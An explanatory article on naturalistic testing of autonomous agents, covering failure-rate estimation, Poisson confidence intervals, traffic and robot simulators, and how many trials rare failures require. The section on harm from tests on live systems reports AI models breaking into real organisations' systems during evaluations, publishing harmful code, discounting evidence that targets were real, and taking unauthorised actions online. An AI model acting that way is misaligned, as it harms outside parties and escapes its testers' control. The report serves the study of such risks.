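# Testing autonomous agents in naturalistic environments: cost, coverage of rare failures and statistical analysis

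## What a naturalistic test measures

Naturalistic testing measures how often an autonomous agent fails in ordinary use. An agent is any system that chooses its own actions in response to its surroundings, such as a driverless car, a warehouse robot or a language model that can use tools. The tester lets the agent act in conditions that arise as often as they do in real life, records what happens and counts the failures. Engineers developed most of the method for driverless cars, usually to find out whether the cars crash less often than human drivers do. More recently, developers of language models have begun to apply it to conversations.

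The simplest test of this kind puts a car in traffic and divides its crashes by its miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, calculated this rate for the robotaxi company Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver between 2021 and 2024, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They had 64 crashes that a person would normally report to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. The study's figure for human drivers was 4.06, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. The cars met each difficulty about as often as their passengers' trips produced it, so the researchers did not need to guess where the cars were weak.

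### Scenarios, failures and the natural distribution

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) sets out the mathematics behind this division. A scenario, x, is one stretch of driving, described by the successive states of all the vehicles and the actions of the vehicles around the car under test. The natural distribution, p, gives the probability of each scenario in real traffic, where some occur constantly and others almost never. The failure event, F, is the set of scenarios that end in a crash, and the failure rate, μ, is the probability of F when scenarios are drawn from p.

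Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity*, write the same quantity as a sum over scenarios, with x now standing only for the circumstances that the car faces:

μ = Σ P(F | x) · p(x)

Each term in μ is P(F | x), the agent's chance of failing in scenario x, multiplied by the frequency of that scenario. A scenario in which the car always fails adds almost nothing to μ if it occurs once in a billion trips, while a failure that happens once in ten thousand ordinary junctions can add a good deal. P(F | x) can be anywhere between 0 and 1 because many agents act differently on two runs of the same scenario.

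Nobody can list every scenario, so testers estimate the sum by sampling. They draw n scenarios independently from p, run the agent in each, and divide failures by trials:

estimated μ = (number of failures) / n

Statisticians call this crude Monte Carlo. "Monte Carlo" means estimation by random sampling, and "crude" means that the samples are drawn from p without adjustment.

### When the estimate is unbiased

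An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the study equals the true value. Crude Monte Carlo is unbiased because each trial drawn from p fails with probability μ, so n trials produce nμ failures on average, and dividing by n gives μ. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the agent works, so the method suits an outside tester who cannot look inside it. The method assumes that the sample follows p and that every label is right.

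The Waymo figures show how much a result depends on those assumptions. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in the study period, so *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS announcement, excluded freeways from the human figures. The crash rate it estimated is for ordinary streets in four cities and gives no information about freeways. In a simulator, the tester has to create p, which is harder. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that an unbiased crash rate requires simulated drivers who match real ones both in their everyday manoeuvres and in how often they crash.

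Teoh and colleagues put more work into labelling incidents than into calculating the rate. They began with 1,692 federal records from several companies, which described 977 separate incidents. They discarded 239 that had happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or had occurred with the automation switched off, and two more that lacked a usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Only 22% qualified, even with the "maybe" cases included. They call this coding "necessarily subjective", and they required two of the three authors to agree on each case. Because so many incidents fell outside F, a slightly looser definition could have raised the count considerably. If a grader (the person or program that labels the runs) misses one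 failure in five, the measured rate will be, on average, four fifths of the true rate, however many miles the cars drive.

### Precision and the Poisson model

An unbiased estimate of a failure rate is correct on average over many studies, but a tester usually has only one. Suppose an agent fails on average once in 10,000 trials, and 100 laboratories each run 5,000 trials. About 61 of them will see no failures and report a rate of zero. About 30 will see one failure and report twice the true rate, and most of the others will report four times the true rate. The 100 reports should average close to the true rate, even though none of them is correct.

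Most of those laboratories underestimate the failure rate. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, warn that the rarity of failures leads to dangerous underestimates that testers can hardly detect. A laboratory that has observed no failures cannot tell from its own data that its estimate is too low.

The error of the estimate follows from the variance of a single trial, μ(1 − μ). When μ is small, the typical error after n trials is about 1/√(nμ) as a fraction of μ. Since nμ is the expected number of failures, precision depends on how many failures the test produces, and even a million trials may give a poor estimate if few of them fail. The typical error is 10% of the true rate with 100 expected failures and 50% with four, so rarer failures need more trials to reach the same precision.

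Miles do not divide naturally into trials, and for them statisticians use the Poisson model. It assumes that failures occur independently of one another, at some average rate per mile, and that any short stretch of road has only a tiny chance of producing one. The expected count λ, which is the rate times the miles, then fixes the probability of every possible count k:

P(k) = e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!

The laboratory figures above come from this formula with λ = 0.5. Counts typically differ from λ by about √λ, so a count of 64 crashes has an error of about eight, or one eighth of the count. The model still applies when failure rates differ between streets and cities, but the result is then an average over the miles driven. It does not apply when failures cluster, for instance when one software fault affects a whole fleet on the same day.

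Testers usually report this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, most often 95%. For 64 crashes in 50 million miles, the exact Poisson interval is about 49 to 82 crashes, or roughly 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles, far below the human rate of 4.06. The interval accounts only for chance variation in the number of crashes, so the true rate can lie outside it if crashes were mislabelled or the roads were unrepresentative.

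The difference between an estimate and its precision is clearest when the count is zero. According to Waymo's published figures, by June 2026 its cars had driven 8.6 million driverless miles in the Atlanta area and 67.1 million in Los Angeles without a crash that caused serious injury, so the estimated rate is zero in both places. Waymo puts the human rate at 0.22 such crashes per million miles in Atlanta and 0.15 in Los Angeles. At those rates, human drivers would average about two such crashes over the Atlanta distance, and under the Poisson model they would have about a 15% chance of having none. Over the Los Angeles distance they would average about ten, and the chance of having none would be less than 1 in 20,000. The Los Angeles record is therefore strong evidence of better-than-human driving on this measure, while the Atlanta record alone is weak evidence.

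### Measuring a rate and searching for failures

Much testing of agents aims to find failures, which Arief and colleagues call falsification, rather than to estimate how often they occur, which they call probabilistic evaluation. To find failures, a tester may write difficult scenarios by hand or run an adversarial search, in which a program keeps altering the scenario until the agent fails. Either can be far quicker than waiting for the same failures to occur in traffic, and one reproducible failure is enough to start a repair. But the share of runs that end in failure depends on how the tester chose them, and a better search will find more failures in the same car. Li and colleagues note that researchers usually judge methods for finding critical scenarios by the proportion of critical scenarios they find, and that it is hard to measure the car's own performance with such methods.

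Liu and colleagues put one driving system, the open-source Autoware.Universe, through both kinds of test. Their scenario test resembles a driving examination. When the scenario is a car cutting in, for example, they rate the difficulty of each version by how hard the tested car must brake, drop the trivial and physically impossible versions, and sample the hard ones most densely. They state that they don't choose these cases by how often they occur in traffic or use them to estimate a crash rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Autoware.Universe passed 6 of 14 scenario types. It never hit a car that cut in, but it collided in 79% of trials in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk.

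In simulated traffic the same system had about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate in Michigan. The team made dangerous manoeuvres more frequent and corrected for this by weighting. The crash rate can't be calculated from the 14 scores, because they don't measure how often pedestrians step out in front of cars. The 79% would be the same however often that happened.

A test in traffic can also reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. For example, Autoware.Universe froze in a small roundabout when an entering car intruded slightly, but only when the two cars were in a particular position relative to each other. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

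A suite and a natural sample can also rank two agents in opposite orders. In the invented example below, one trip in 1,000 contains a hard scenario, and the suite contains only hard scenarios.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in hard scenarios (the suite's score) | 10% | 30% |
| Failures on ordinary trips | 5 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failures in natural use | 6 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |

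Agent B fails three times as often as A in the suite but a third less often in use, because ordinary trips are much more common than hard ones. This ranking depends on p. If hard scenarios made up one trip in 500, the two agents would fail equally often, and if they were more common than that, A would be safer. The ranking also depends on F. If B's failures in hard scenarios kill people while A's ordinary failures dent bumpers, a single rate that counts them equally is the wrong measure, and the tester should estimate a separate rate for each level of harm. Waymo does something similar when it reports serious injuries, injuries of any kind and airbag deployments separately.

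### Robots and conversations

The same definitions apply outside driving. For a robot that lifts items off a conveyor belt, a trial is one lift, p is the mix of items that actually arrives on the belt, and F might be a dropped item. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the natural distribution and the failure event for decision-making agents in general, and lists robotics among the applications.

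Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI apply the method to ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a uniform random sample of users' messages from recent conversations, keep each conversation up to that message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies, and the number of failures per 100,000 replies is their forecast of the rate after release. Here p is the stream of real user messages, excluding those from business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecast doesn't cover those.

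The unit of exposure matters here, as it does with miles and trips. Ten failures per 100,000 replies is the same rate as one failure in 500 conversations if conversations are 20 replies long and failures are independent, though the first figure sounds rarer.

Williams and colleagues also compared the uniform sample with a hard suite, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. They examined 13 cases in which a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The hard prompts showed the right direction of change in 7 of the 13, about what would be expected by chance, and the uniform sample did so in 12. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but both sets of prompts came from real users, so the main difference was how the researchers had selected them.

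### The complaint against naturalistic testing

In the introduction to their 2025 paper, Yang and colleagues make a common complaint among engineers who test agents, that naturalistic testing is inefficient and expensive and covers too few of the scenarios in which agents are prone to fail. They don't measure these problems, but there are figures that bear on each. Waymo's cars had one police-reportable crash about every 780,000 miles, and the miles in between added little to the estimate of the crash rate. The simulated traffic test of Autoware.Universe took about 936 hours on 36-core cloud machines to complete about 3,500 laps of a small course, even though the test made dangerous manoeuvres more frequent.

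OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its method at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, and OpenAI still runs adversarial tests for such failures.

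## Building the environment: live settings, recorded behaviour and simulators

Testers obtain natural situations mainly by running the agent in the real world, driving a real car on a closed track among virtual traffic, or building a simulator whose drivers behave like recorded ones. Live operation gives the right distribution of situations without any modelling, but it is slow and failures can hurt people. Simulation is faster and endangers nobody on the road, but a small mistake in how the simulated drivers behave can make the measured crash rate badly wrong.

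### Operation in the real world

For a live test, the tester supplies the agent, a place to run it and a way to record what happens. The agent encounters weather, pedestrians and other drivers as often as they occur on those streets at those hours. Some people may drive differently around a driverless car, and a live test includes that behaviour too.

A real car can't drive faster than real time, so a company can gather miles more quickly only by running more cars. Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), write that evaluating a car's safety in natural traffic is impractical because it would take hundreds of millions of miles. The test data also cover only the places where the cars drove and the software they were running, which the developer may have replaced by the time the cars have driven enough miles.

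Live testing also has the drawback that a precise estimate of the failure rate requires many real failures. Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes happened on public streets, where other road users had not agreed to take part in a test.

### Harm from tests on live systems

Agents that work on computers can also harm outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude AI models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests. Anthropic's longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), adds a fourth. The tests measured hacking ability rather than behaviour in ordinary use, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released products.

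In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a machine in a fictional scenario. It was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the tests knew. In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and in four runs the model attacked the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In another exercise, the model published harmful code in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the code in less than an hour, and the model used what it gained to enter a security company's systems.

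Anthropic's first review found such outcomes in only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the time of its July report had not noticed the break-ins on their own.

At first Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on faulty operations, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the harmful code, had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real. When researchers reran it from midway points in the test and made that evidence clearer, it mostly carried on unless the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped by itself on realising that its target was real, but it did so in only about 5% of reruns from the same point. A tester therefore can't keep an agent away from outsiders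 just by telling it that nothing is real. The tester has to isolate the agent physically, check the isolation before the run and watch for breaches during it.

Some testers accept the risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, intentionally gave Mythos 5 live internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there.

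Anthropic then rebuilt the situation in an actual simulation, where nobody could be hurt. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. It is hard to infer behaviour in real use from these figures. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that something about the setting was fake, and it might have acted differently on a system it took to be real. The program running the test was also set up to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often the conditions behind that behaviour, such as an impossible task, arise in use. The 82% therefore estimates P(F | x) for one contrived kind of scenario, with p(x) unknown.

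### A real car among virtual traffic

A closed track removes most of the danger to outsiders and keeps the real vehicle. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes a University of Michigan set-up in which a real driverless car drives on an empty track among computer-generated vehicles. The simulated traffic is based on data from sensors at junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit, which record each road user's type, speed and direction. The team used Mcity's urban track and a highway track in Ypsilanti.

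The car's brakes, tyres and steering are real, so the test includes delays and skids that a simulator might get wrong. But it doesn't test whether the car's cameras would have detected the other vehicles, because those vehicles are virtual. The test is also limited to the roads on the track, and every hour of driving needs a car, a site and staff. Mcity reports a 99.99% reduction in the miles required, but this comes from making the virtual drivers dangerous more often than real ones. With ordinary virtual traffic, the car would encounter dangerous situations no more often than on a road.

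### Fitting a traffic model to recorded driving

The simplest simulator replays a recording. In a driving test, each surrounding vehicle repeats the path that a real one took, so the traffic is realistic until the car under test does something the original car did not. If it brakes earlier, the recorded vehicle behind it will not slow down as a human driver would, and may hit it. Replayed conversations have a similar weakness when the agent is a language model. Older traffic simulators, such as the widely used SUMO, let simulated drivers react by giving them hand-written rules for following other vehicles, changing lanes and judging whether a gap is large enough to enter. Real drivers behave in more varied ways than these rules produce.

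Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, built a simulator whose drivers react to one another and behave in ways learned from recorded traffic. They modelled a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, one of the most crash-prone in Michigan. Roadside sensors recorded the position and heading of every vehicle 2.5 times a second. The training data covered seven hours of one day and about 17,000 road users.

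The model is a neural network that takes the last two seconds of every vehicle's path and predicts the next two seconds for all of them together. Drivers in the same position do different things, so the network doesn't predict a single path. For each coordinate of a vehicle's position it gives a normal distribution with a centre m and a spread s. If the recorded value was a, the penalty for that prediction is:

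ln s + (a − m)² / (2s²)

Training the network minimises its total penalty over the recording. The second term is large when the prediction is far from what the driver did, and a wide spread reduces it. The first term rises with the spread, so a network that gave vague predictions everywhere would score badly. Yan and colleagues also trained a second network to distinguish simulated paths from recorded ones, and rewarded the first network for paths that the second could not tell from recorded ones. This discourages faults that develop over several steps, such as drifting off the road.

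To run the model forward, the program starts from a two-second clip of real traffic and repeats the following steps:

1. The network predicts a distribution for the next position of each vehicle.
2. The program draws one position at random from each distribution and moves the vehicles there.
3. It removes vehicles that have left the roundabout and adds new ones at the entrances, at random times but with the average frequency in the data.
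4. It adds the new positions to the record and returns to the first step.

Each cycle covers 0.4 seconds, so an hour of traffic takes 9,000 cycles. In a test of a driverless car, the car's software controls one vehicle and the network controls the rest.

### How small errors become large ones

A model can imitate everyday driving very well and still crash far too often. Vehicles at the real roundabout had 1.21 crashes per 10,000 km, or about one every 8,300 km. At an average speed of 8 metres per second, a vehicle covers 3.2 metres in each cycle, so there is about one crash per 2.6 million moves. A model that wrongly sent a vehicle into another in one move per 100,000 would have a crash rate about 26 times the real one.

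Crashes also come from the extreme end of ordinary behaviour, where a small change in the spread has a large effect. Suppose drivers enter the roundabout with an average of 4 seconds to spare, the margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 second, and a margin below zero means a crash. About 32 entries in a million then end in a crash. If the simulated drivers have the same average but a standard deviation of 1.1 seconds, about 138 in a million do, and with 0.9 seconds, about 4. A 10% error in the standard deviation, which would be hard to see on a graph, therefore multiplies the crash rate by about four or divides it by about seven.

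Errors also accumulate, because the network's output at one step is its input at the next. If it misplaces a vehicle slightly, its next predictions start from a situation slightly unlike any in the recording. Those predictions are less accurate, so the vehicle moves further off, and the drivers around it react to its odd position. The network is weakest just before a crash, because Yan and colleagues trained it overwhelmingly on normal driving. The training data contain few examples of drivers swerving or braking at the last moment, so the simulated vehicles often fail to do so. Yan and colleagues note that earlier learned simulators had crash rates well above those of real traffic.

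Such errors can bias a safety test in either direction. If the simulated drivers are too careful, the tested car meets too few dangerous situations and appears safer than it is. If they are too reckless, the car's crash count includes crashes that real drivers would have avoided.

### Correcting the crash rate

Yan and colleagues dealt with the excess crashes by adding two components to the cycle. Before moving the vehicles, the program checks whether any would collide. If so, it usually passes the planned moves to a "safety mapping network", which pushes the vehicles apart. They trained this network to imitate a simple physical rule, a repulsive force between vehicles that are about to hit each other. Sometimes the program lets the crash happen instead, with a probability that depends on the type of crash.

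They found this acceptance probability by trial and error. They guessed a value, ran the simulator, measured its crash rate and updated the guess:

new probability = old probability × (real crash rate / simulated crash rate)

If a probability of 0.1 gave five times as many crashes as it should, for example, the next guess would be 0.02. Once the overall rate was right, the researchers adjusted the probabilities for rear-end, angle and sideswipe crashes separately until the mix of crash types matched police reports. Without the safety network, the error in the crash rate was several orders of magnitude larger.

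The finished simulator had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with a measured real-world rate of 1.21. Yan and colleagues had tuned the model to reproduce the measured rate, so the match is not an independent test of it. The measured rate is also uncertain because it comes from 14 crashes in about 75 days. Its 95% Poisson interval is roughly 0.7 to 2.0 crashes per 10,000 km, so the simulator's rate could be much further from the true rate than from the measured one.

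The measures that they did not tune in this way are better evidence. They compared real and simulated distributions using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap:

H = √( ½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))² )

P(x) is the share of real observations with the value x, and Q(x) is the share of simulated ones. H was 0.04 for vehicle speeds, compared with 0.19 for SUMO, and 0.03 for the distances between vehicles, compared with 0.17. It was also below 0.1 for crash severity and for near misses, which were measured using distances below 10 metres and the time between one vehicle leaving a small patch of road and another entering it. The severity result gives no information about serious injuries, because of the 520 crashes police recorded at the roundabout from 2016 to 2020, 498 caused no injury and 22 caused minor ones.

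The simulator produced an hour of traffic in about 24 minutes, and Yan and colleagues ran about 15,000 hours of it on a cluster with 1,000 processor cores. A single real roundabout would take almost two years to produce that much traffic. The simulator omits pedestrians, cyclists and trailers, because Yan and colleagues excluded the few recorded moments that included them. The model supplies positions, not camera images, so testing the car's vision requires connecting the model to a separate graphics simulator. Yan and colleagues also warn that people may drive differently around a driverless car, and their recordings contain only human traffic.

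Extending the method to a whole city would require recordings from every difficult junction. Yan and colleagues propose using learned models at the junctions and simpler rules on the roads between them. They tried this on a small network with one roundabout and one four-way stop, but the traffic simulator SUMO generated the data they used as real traffic, so the trial did not show whether the combination matches traffic on actual roads.

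### Agreement between simulated and real robots

Robot researchers have recently compared simulated and real results more directly, because they can run the same controller in both. Many use a world model, a video generator trained on recordings of robots. The controller, called a policy, chooses an action, and the world model generates what the robot's cameras would see next. The policy responds to the new images, and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends. Another model then grades the video.

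*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared such a simulator with RoboArena, a ranking of policies based on tests with real robots. Eight policies made 4,186 simulated attempts of 30 seconds each, which took 100 hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor. The results correlated with RoboArena's scores at r = 0.989. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies and 540 attempts, but its world model received each policy's actions in advance, so the policies didn't have to react to generated images. *WorldComposer* (2026), which uses virtual scenes modelled on real ones, reports a correlation of 0.91 over three tasks.

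These high correlations don't show that the simulated success rates are right. A correlation equals 1 whenever the simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line, even if every simulated score is 15 points too high. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) proposes that a world model should preserve the ranking of policies, their success rates and their risks. A correlation mainly tests the ranking, and it can be high even when the ranking is partly wrong. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested a comparison model that had a correlation of 0.91 but underrated the three best of eight policies. Their real success rates were 79%, 82% and 85%, and the model's estimates were too low by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points, which put the best policy below the other two. PrimeSim's own world model ranked all eight correctly, and its estimates were off by 2.8 points on average.

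More often the errors make robots look better than they are. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports that simulated and real scores correlate strongly on four tasks, but that the simulated scores are slightly higher. Both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also made tasks easier, although the size of the bias is uncertain because there were only five real attempts per task and policy. *DreamTrue* (2026) identifies one cause, which is that the older world models sometimes generated video of the robot succeeding after a failed grasp. A likely reason is that robot recordings contain many more successes than failures, just as traffic recordings contain few crashes.

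World models can also create failures that the policy did not cause. Jeon and colleagues explain that a world model usually learns from real images but has to generate new images from its own earlier ones, so its errors build up during a long attempt. An object may vanish from the robot's hand, and a grader that records only success or failure would count this against the policy. Jeon and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model partly on its own imperfect images. They also instructed the grader to look for such glitches and to give partial credit for progress before them.

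The quality of world models varies widely. *BWM* (2026) compares six of them on the same five policies and reports correlations from 0.483 to 0.986. With so few policies, these correlations are imprecise. BWM's own model had a correlation of 0.978, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.999. BWM, PrimeSim and DreamTrue used a conventional simulator as the reference, so their figures don't measure agreement with real robots.

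DreamTrue's method cut the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. That error is small enough to choose between a policy that succeeds 30% of the time and one that succeeds 85%, but it is about 70 times the failure rate of a robot that fails once in 1,000 attempts. A few real trials can help correct a simulator's bias, but at that failure rate most small sets of trials would contain no failures.

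## How many trials a rare failure requires

The number of trials depends on what the tester wants to show. Showing that a failure rate is below some limit takes the fewest trials, measuring the rate takes many more, and showing that one agent is slightly safer than another often takes more again. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, calculated all three numbers for driverless cars and is the source of Liu and Feng's figure of hundreds of millions of miles. Its benchmark was American drivers in 2013, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

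### Setting a limit when nothing has failed

Suppose an agent fails with probability F on each trial and succeeds with probability R = 1 − F. If the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is R^n. A tester who has seen n clean trials can reason that if the true failure rate were F or higher, such a clean record would have had a chance of R^n at most. The smaller that chance, the more confidently the tester can say that the rate is below F:

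C = 1 − R^n

Solving for n gives the number of clean trials needed for confidence C:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

When F is small, ln(R) is almost exactly −F. At 95% confidence, ln(1 − C) is −2.996, so the tester needs about 3/F trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For a car, each mile can count as a trial. With F at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the formula gives 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour. The fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. The required distance falls to 64 million miles at 50% confidence, a level that Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components, and rises to 423 million at 99%.

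The 95% confidence level means that a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would complete 275 million miles without a death only 5% of the time. A more dangerous car would do so less often. The probability that a car which passes this test is safer than human drivers is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the tester knew about the car beforehand.

The failure-free test also rejects many cars that meet the safety requirement. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how ISO 21448, an international standard for driver assistance and automated driving, uses the test. In the standard's example, an automatic emergency brake must not brake without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. The car passes only if it never brakes without cause over the required distance. But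 a car with half the permitted rate would average 1.5 unwarranted brakings over that distance and pass only 22% of the time. A car with a tenth of the permitted rate would still fail about one test in four.

A tester can avoid this by planning a longer test that allows a few failures. At 95% confidence, a test that allows one failure needs 4.74/F trials, and one that allows two needs 6.30/F. If F is the death rate for human drivers, these are 435 million and 578 million miles.

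The tester must choose the number of allowed failures before the test starts. Suppose a tester allows no failures, sees one, and then extends the test to the length that would have allowed one. A car exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending the test after a failure. If the failure is serious enough, the developer has to modify the system and begin a new test. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which uses the rule of three to decide when to stop collecting an agent's conversations, similarly warns that the 95% confidence level is only approximate if the tester checks the count after every conversation.

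A test with no failures means little unless the number of trials is known. No failures in 50 runs is consistent with a failure rate of nearly 6%, while none in 50,000 limits the rate to 0.006%. A developer could report either result as "0%", and could also round a small number of failures down to 0%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which looked at how AI developers report such results, notes that 0% with no denominator or rounding rule does not even establish that there were no failures.

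### Measuring the rate to a given precision

To measure the failure rate, the tester needs failures to count. Under the Poisson model, a count of x failures has a typical error of √x, and a 95% confidence interval reaches about z = 1.96 times that error on either side. The half-width of the interval, as a fraction of the estimate, is then:

δ = z√x / x = z / √x

Turning this round gives the number of failures needed for a chosen precision:

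x = (z / δ)²

Estimating a failure rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, failures. Estimating it to within 10% requires 384, and to within 5% requires 1,537. These counts are the same for every agent, and the tester divides them by the failure rate to get the number of trials. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the fleet of 100 cars. The formula relies on a normal approximation to the Poisson distribution, which Kalra and Paddock use when they expect more than 30 failures.

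The calculation also implies about 96 deaths during the test. Even 8.8 billion miles may be slightly too few, because the Poisson model assumes independent events, but Kalra and Paddock count deaths, and one crash can kill several people.

### Showing that an agent beats a benchmark

Regulators may care less about the exact rate than about whether the car is safer than a human driver. Let H be the human rate, and suppose the car's true rate is lower by a fraction A, so that it equals (1 − A)H. The tester begins by assuming that the car is no better than H and gives up that assumption only if the upper end of the car's confidence interval is below H:

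(x + z√x) / n < H

Here z is 1.645, because the tester wants 95% confidence on one side only. Replacing x by its expected value, n(1 − A)H, and solving for n gives:

n = (1 − A)H · (z / (A·H))²

For a car that is 20% safer than human drivers, n is about 5 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 54 deaths over that distance and the car about 43. A count of 43 is just low enough to pass, but the actual count is about as likely to be above 43 as below it. The car therefore has only about a 50% chance of passing, even though it is safer.

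Statisticians call this chance the power of the test. To raise it to 80%, the tester adds 0.842 to z, which leaves room for an unlucky count:

n = (1 − A)H · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (A·H))²

This gives about 11 billion miles, over which the car would cause about 99 deaths and human drivers 124. The fleet would need about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for injuries and crashes, which are far more common:

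| Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure to show that the car's rate is no higher | Miles to measure the car's rate to within 20% | Miles to show that the car's rate is 20% lower, with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths: 1.09 | 275 million (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 11 billion (500 years) |
| Reported injuries: 77 | 3.9 million (2 months) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) |
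| Reported crashes: 190 | 1.6 million (1 month) | 51 million (2.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The figures in years are for the same fleet of 100 cars. That fleet could test a claim about crashes within a few years, but a low crash rate doesn't show that the death rate is low. A car might have fewer small collisions than human drivers and still be more likely to hit a pedestrian at speed.

The regulator could also require only that the car be no more than slightly worse than human drivers, a test Kalra and Paddock suggest. If the regulator tolerated a death rate 10% above the human rate and the car's true rate was 20% below it, the gap between the tolerated and true rates would be 30% of H instead of 20%. The formula then gives about 5 billion miles at 80% power, which is less than half the earlier figure but still more than 200 years of driving.

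### Why a safer agent is harder to assess

As an agent improves, testers have fewer failures to learn from. Halving the failure rate doubles the number of trials needed for the same relative precision. A car ten times safer than human drivers would have to drive 88 billion miles before testers knew its death rate to within 20%.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three small language models on arithmetic word problems, generating about 100,000 versions of each problem by changing the names and numbers. The most reliable combinations of model and problem failed too rarely for the team to estimate their failure rates within the computing budget, so the team left them out of the main results.

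Showing that an agent beats a fixed benchmark takes fewer trials when the improvement is large. For a car that is 5% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 215 billion miles at 80% power, which would take the fleet nearly 10,000 years. An exact Poisson calculation gives about 1.8 billion miles for a car that is 50% safer and about 580 million for one that is 80% safer. Large improvements require the exact calculation because the normal approximation fails when few deaths are expected. For the 80% improvement, the approximation gives 177 million miles, which is too few because even a car with no deaths needs 275 million.

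Developers also need many trials to compare a new version with an old one. Suppose the current car is ten times safer than human drivers and the next version is 20% safer than the current one. Even if the tester knew the current car's death rate exactly, showing the improvement with 80% power would take about 113 billion miles of driving.

### One failure in ten million conversations

The formulas apply equally to language models, with conversations in place of miles. Consider a harmful failure that occurs once in 10 million independent conversations. A service that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten of these failures daily. In a test of one million conversations, the chance of seeing at least one is:

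1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, about nine in ten tests of 1 million conversations would find nothing. The rule of three would then give a 95% upper bound of 3 failures per million, which is 30 times the true rate. The tester needs about 7 million conversations for an even chance of seeing the failure at least once, and about 30 million without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 10 million. Measuring the rate to within 20% takes about 960 million conversations.

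More frequent failures can also go unnoticed on an ordinary benchmark. On one of Kim and colleagues' problems, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct failed 0.0614% of the time, when each gave its majority answer from 16 attempts. A test of 1,000 such questions would show no errors 78% of the time for the first model and 54% for the second. Each model would appear perfect more often than not, although the second fails more than twice as often as the first. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes 10 million trials.

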